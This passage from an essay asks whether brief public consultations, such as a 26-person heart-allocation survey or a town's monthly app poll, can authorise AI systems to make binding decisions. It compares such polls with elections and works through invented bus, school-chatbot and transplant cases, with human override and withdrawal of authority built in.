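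The researchers then asked each participant ten more randomly chosen questions. The learned weights predicted 76% of the answers, and 91% when the researchers did not count misses as errors on pairs whose predicted utilities differed by no more than 0.1. Language models that were also given participants' explanations did no better than the weighted sum, although only 13 people gave explanations.

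The largest average weights across participants were for years of life gained (0.37) and survival on the waiting list (0.28). Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy on records from early 2019 to maximise the averaged utility, then tested it in a simulation of the rest of that year. They compared it with current US policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years.

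| Outcome | Current policy | Most years gained | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival among those still waiting | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
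| Miles each heart travels | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best achievable utility | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The last row doesn't show that forty questions were enough, because its scores use the same averaged utility that the survey produced. The trained policy scored 0.441, which is 95% of the 0.466 scored by an allocation with perfect knowledge of future patients and donors. That percentage measures how well the policy optimised for the weights it was given. If the weights were wrong, the policy could still score 95% while giving hearts to the wrong people.

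The simple rule reached 92% without consulting anyone, so about nine-tenths of the improvement over current policy didn't require a survey. The survey changed the balance of outcomes. Compared with the simple rule, the trained policy produced 0.11 fewer years of life per donor but raised transplant rates for both disadvantaged groups.

The outcomes in the rows above the score support the trained policy better than the score does. The trained policy beat current policy on every outcome except distance, so anyone who cares little about distance should prefer it, however they weigh the other outcomes. A short consultation can be enough when one option wins on nearly everything, because the exact weights hardly matter. This argument still relies on the simulation and on the predictions of how long patients will live.

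The weights matter more when the choice is close, but the evidence for them is limited in those cases. Only 26 people completed the survey, all reached through academic communities, and the researchers removed those who gave up partway. They note that 26 is comparable to the number of large heart-transplant centres in the country, but the participants may still not share the priorities of patients or surgeons. The ten extra questions only tested whether the weights predicted further quick answers, so we don't know whether people would answer the same way after talking to someone on the waiting list.

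### A ballot is also brief

Even a perfect set of weights would not give an AI the right to allocate hearts or buses. Someone might reply that voting is brief too. Ruth spends a minute in a polling booth every few years and helps to decide who runs the council, whereas she taps the town's app twelve times a year. It may seem odd that her vote can help authorise a council but her taps can't authorise a bus planner.

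The reply is right that a vote can be short, but an election's authority comes from much more than the time people spend voting.

| | Council election | The town's monthly poll |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Residents know the date weeks ahead and what their votes will decide | A question appears on a phone, with no mention of £6 million |
| **Debate** | Rival candidates answer one another in public | The AI can send private messages that no opponent sees |
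| **Known powers** | The law limits what the winners may do, and courts can stop them | Residents have never agreed to any limits |
| **Accountability** | Residents can question councillors and vote them out | The AI has no seat to lose |
| **Repeat votes** | The next election can remove the winners | The next poll rates a new plan, but doesn't ask whether the AI should continue |

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that a sophisticated AI process should not replace voting, even though every vote is an imperfect picture of what people want. Each person has one vote, so voters know how a ballot counts, and everyone knows that everyone else knows it too. People have no such shared understanding of how a language model turns thousands of written opinions into a verdict. The model can produce a plausible justification for almost any result, and nobody can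 hold it responsible for the one it gave.

They also see a danger in claiming to know exactly what the public wants. Officials can normally be voted out when they lose an argument, but one who claims to embody the people's will can treat opponents as mistaken about their own wishes. Democracies therefore give citizens repeated chances to challenge and change decisions.

Revel and Pénigaud would use AI to summarise what people think, find common ground and show where they disagree, but leave binding decisions to institutions that answer to citizens. Lazar and Manuali similarly conclude in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* that language models can strengthen public discussion but should be kept out of formal decisions.

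This argument is convincing when the AI writes the verdict, but less so against a plain count of taps, which residents could check for themselves. The council could keep the question to ten seconds and still turn its poll into a short ballot by announcing it in advance, giving opponents space in the app, limiting what the AI may spend, naming a councillor who answers for it, and asking every year whether to keep it.

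That last question may matter most. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) draws on a "ladder" of participation, on which consulting people without giving them power is a token gesture. It argues that real control includes being able to refuse an AI system altogether, and that participation needs legal backing, or "teeth". In the town, a vote against the AI would have teeth if the council had bound itself in advance to switch the AI off in response.

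#### Why not leave it to experts?

A transport engineer might choose better buses than either the AI or the voters. Steingrüber and Baum examine why anyone should prefer a public decision about an AI's rules. When people reasonably disagree about what is right, developers can't justify the rules just by proving them correct, but giving a say to everyone the rules affect might justify them politically.

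They think the best version of this argument concerns coercion. Suppose Ruth's AI assistant refuses to order meat because of its developer's moral views. The refusal doesn't coerce her if she can easily buy meat herself or use another assistant, but it does if every shop takes orders only through that assistant. By this test, the town's AI needs more authority than most chatbots, because residents can't switch to another timetable.

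Maas and Moreno Inglés take a broader view of coercion. They point out that people may be able to avoid a particular AI product, but they can't opt out of AI as a whole because it has become part of medicine, finance and the courts. Both points seem right, and the second is a good reason not to judge each system only by whether it has a competitor.

Another difficulty Steingrüber and Baum raise is that somebody must choose the rules before any vote. If the council lets only residents vote on the late bus, people in the next village can ask who decided to leave them out. A second vote on who may vote would raise the same question. The town can't avoid this problem completely, but an elected council that sets the rules openly, under laws that people already accept and can change, has a much better answer than a developer who sets them alone.

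They end by suggesting a mix of expert judgement and public input. In the town, engineers could rule out timetables that the drivers can't work, and residents could choose among the rest.

### Questions nobody was asked

However the town consults people, its AI will soon face a choice that no poll covered. Ruth has voted on late buses but not on whether to cancel one during a flood. The AI could predict her answer from her earlier ones. It could also predict answers for residents who never respond.

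Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, distinguish using predictions of public preferences to learn something from using them as part of the decision procedure. They suggest that policymakers could use predictions to look for likely objections, check their own beliefs about what the public will accept, and help justify proposals. The first two uses seem safe, since a false alarm only leads to some extra checking. The third needs more care, because a council that cites predicted support to defend a plan may start treating a forecast as consent.

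*The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (2025) makes a related case for AI-based election polls, whose detailed predictions could inform voters and candidates while leaving the voting to people.

Predictions can also fail badly when the choice is complicated. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave language models details about real voters, such as their age, education and political views, and had the models vote in their place. The models matched individual voters' choices 84.5% of the time in two-way US presidential contests. In the Swiss town of Aarau, residents chose among many local projects for a shared budget. There, on a measure that compares options in pairs, the models' agreement was 28% with a survey taken beforehand and under 6% with the actual vote.

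The models were better at predicting results for the whole town because many individual errors cancelled out. Under two voting methods designed to represent different groups of voters fairly, the outcomes matched about 70% on the same measure. Adding AI votes for people likely to stay away also helped restore the result that full turnout would have produced.

The "absent" voters in the experiment had in fact voted. Majumdar and colleagues used survey answers to identify people with weak digital skills, little interest in politics or little trust in institutions, and treated them as missing. This let the researchers check the predictions against actual votes, but people who don't vote may think differently from voters who resemble them. The researchers don't claim that AI ought to vote on anyone's behalf.

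Someone who doesn't vote because she distrusts the council has also made a choice. If an AI predicts her vote and casts it for her, it raises the turnout she wanted to keep low. The council would do better to use the prediction as a reason to visit her district and ask.

#### Patients who can't answer

The case for acting on predictions is stronger in medicine, where an unconscious patient can't answer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, review a proposal to infer such a patient's likely wishes from data about other people. The usual alternative is to ask a relative, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that relatives and other stand-ins predict patients' wishes no better than chance. It also reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, and concludes that a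 prediction should be only one part of the decision.

Even a perfect prediction would differ from a document that the patient signed while well. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that signing such a document authorises others to act, as well as giving them information. The same distinction applies to Ruth, but the case for the AI is weaker because she is awake and has a phone, so the council can rarely claim that it had to guess.

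### Three decisions

In these invented cases, an AI has the results of a short consultation and wants to act on them.

#### A bus the town can cancel

The town's AI proposes an 11 p.m. bus after a poll in which 52% of residents supported it. The council is unsure about the poll's wording and puts p at 75%. If nobody wants the bus, the town loses a few weeks of fuel and wages, so L is 0.25 and the threshold is 20%.

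The AI may run the bus as an eight-week trial if the council has publicly authorised trials and capped their cost. It must consult again before making the bus permanent, when it will have passenger counts as well as opinions. The council's transport officer can cancel the bus on any day, and the council can withdraw the AI's authority at its next meeting.

The same permission should not cover cutting a bus service. The council could restore a cancelled 5 a.m. bus within a week, but a cleaner who had lost her job in the meantime might not get it back. Before cutting any service, the AI should have to ask the people who use it, even if most of the town would never notice its absence.

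#### A rule that shapes later answers

A chatbot used in schools has a rule to present both sides of political disputes. In a ten-minute survey, 70% of 1,000 users say the chatbot should give its own opinion when asked. The developer uses an AI to maintain the chatbot's rules, and that AI proposes changing this rule.

A mistake here would affect millions of conversations. It could also be hard to detect, because if the chatbot's opinions influence its users, the next survey will partly record that influence. Suppose an outside panel sets L at 4, so p must exceed 80%. The survey is unlikely to justify that much confidence, because people judged one sentence and never saw how the chatbot would behave.

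The AI may draft the new rule, write sample conversations and test the change with adults who agree to take part, but it may not adopt the rule. The developer must ask again after people have read the samples, and must include parents and teachers who don't use the chatbot. If the developer then adopts the rule, it should lapse after a year unless a new consultation supports it. The developer should also ask again before using the rule in a different product, such as one that writes to voters.

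A named group at the developer should be able to reverse the change, and an outside regulator should be able to suspend it. Each school should also be able to refuse it, because pupils have to use the chatbot their school has chosen and can't switch to another as an adult at home can.

#### A heart that can go to only one patient

A hospital network's AI ranks patients for donated hearts. A survey like the one by Zilberstein and colleagues suggests new weights, and the AI proposes to use them from tomorrow. Once surgeons transplant a heart, they can't give it to the patient ranked second, who may die waiting. Suppose the public body in charge sets L at 19, so p must exceed 95%.

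Doing nothing would waste the heart, so the new weights must be compared with the existing rule. If they save more patients in every group, p may pass 95% even after a short survey. But a survey of 26 people leaves p far below 95% if the new weights save more patients overall by giving fewer hearts to one group.

No value of p is enough on its own. Most of the public might want people with violent criminal records to wait longer, but the law or medical ethics could still forbid it.

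The AI may run the new weights alongside the old ones and report which patients would have fared differently. It may rank real patients only by a rule that the public body has adopted after giving notice and hearing objections. The public has to be consulted before a heart becomes available, because there is no time to do it then and nobody should hold a vote on a named patient. The public body must consult again before changing the weights, or when a new treatment alters who benefits from a transplant. If a patient's case is unlike any the rule was designed for, the AI must refer it to the doctors.

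The transplant team can overrule the ranking if it records a medical reason, and the public body can suspend the rule. Patients need a way to correct errors in their records while they are still on the list, because an appeal after the operation can't change who received the heart.
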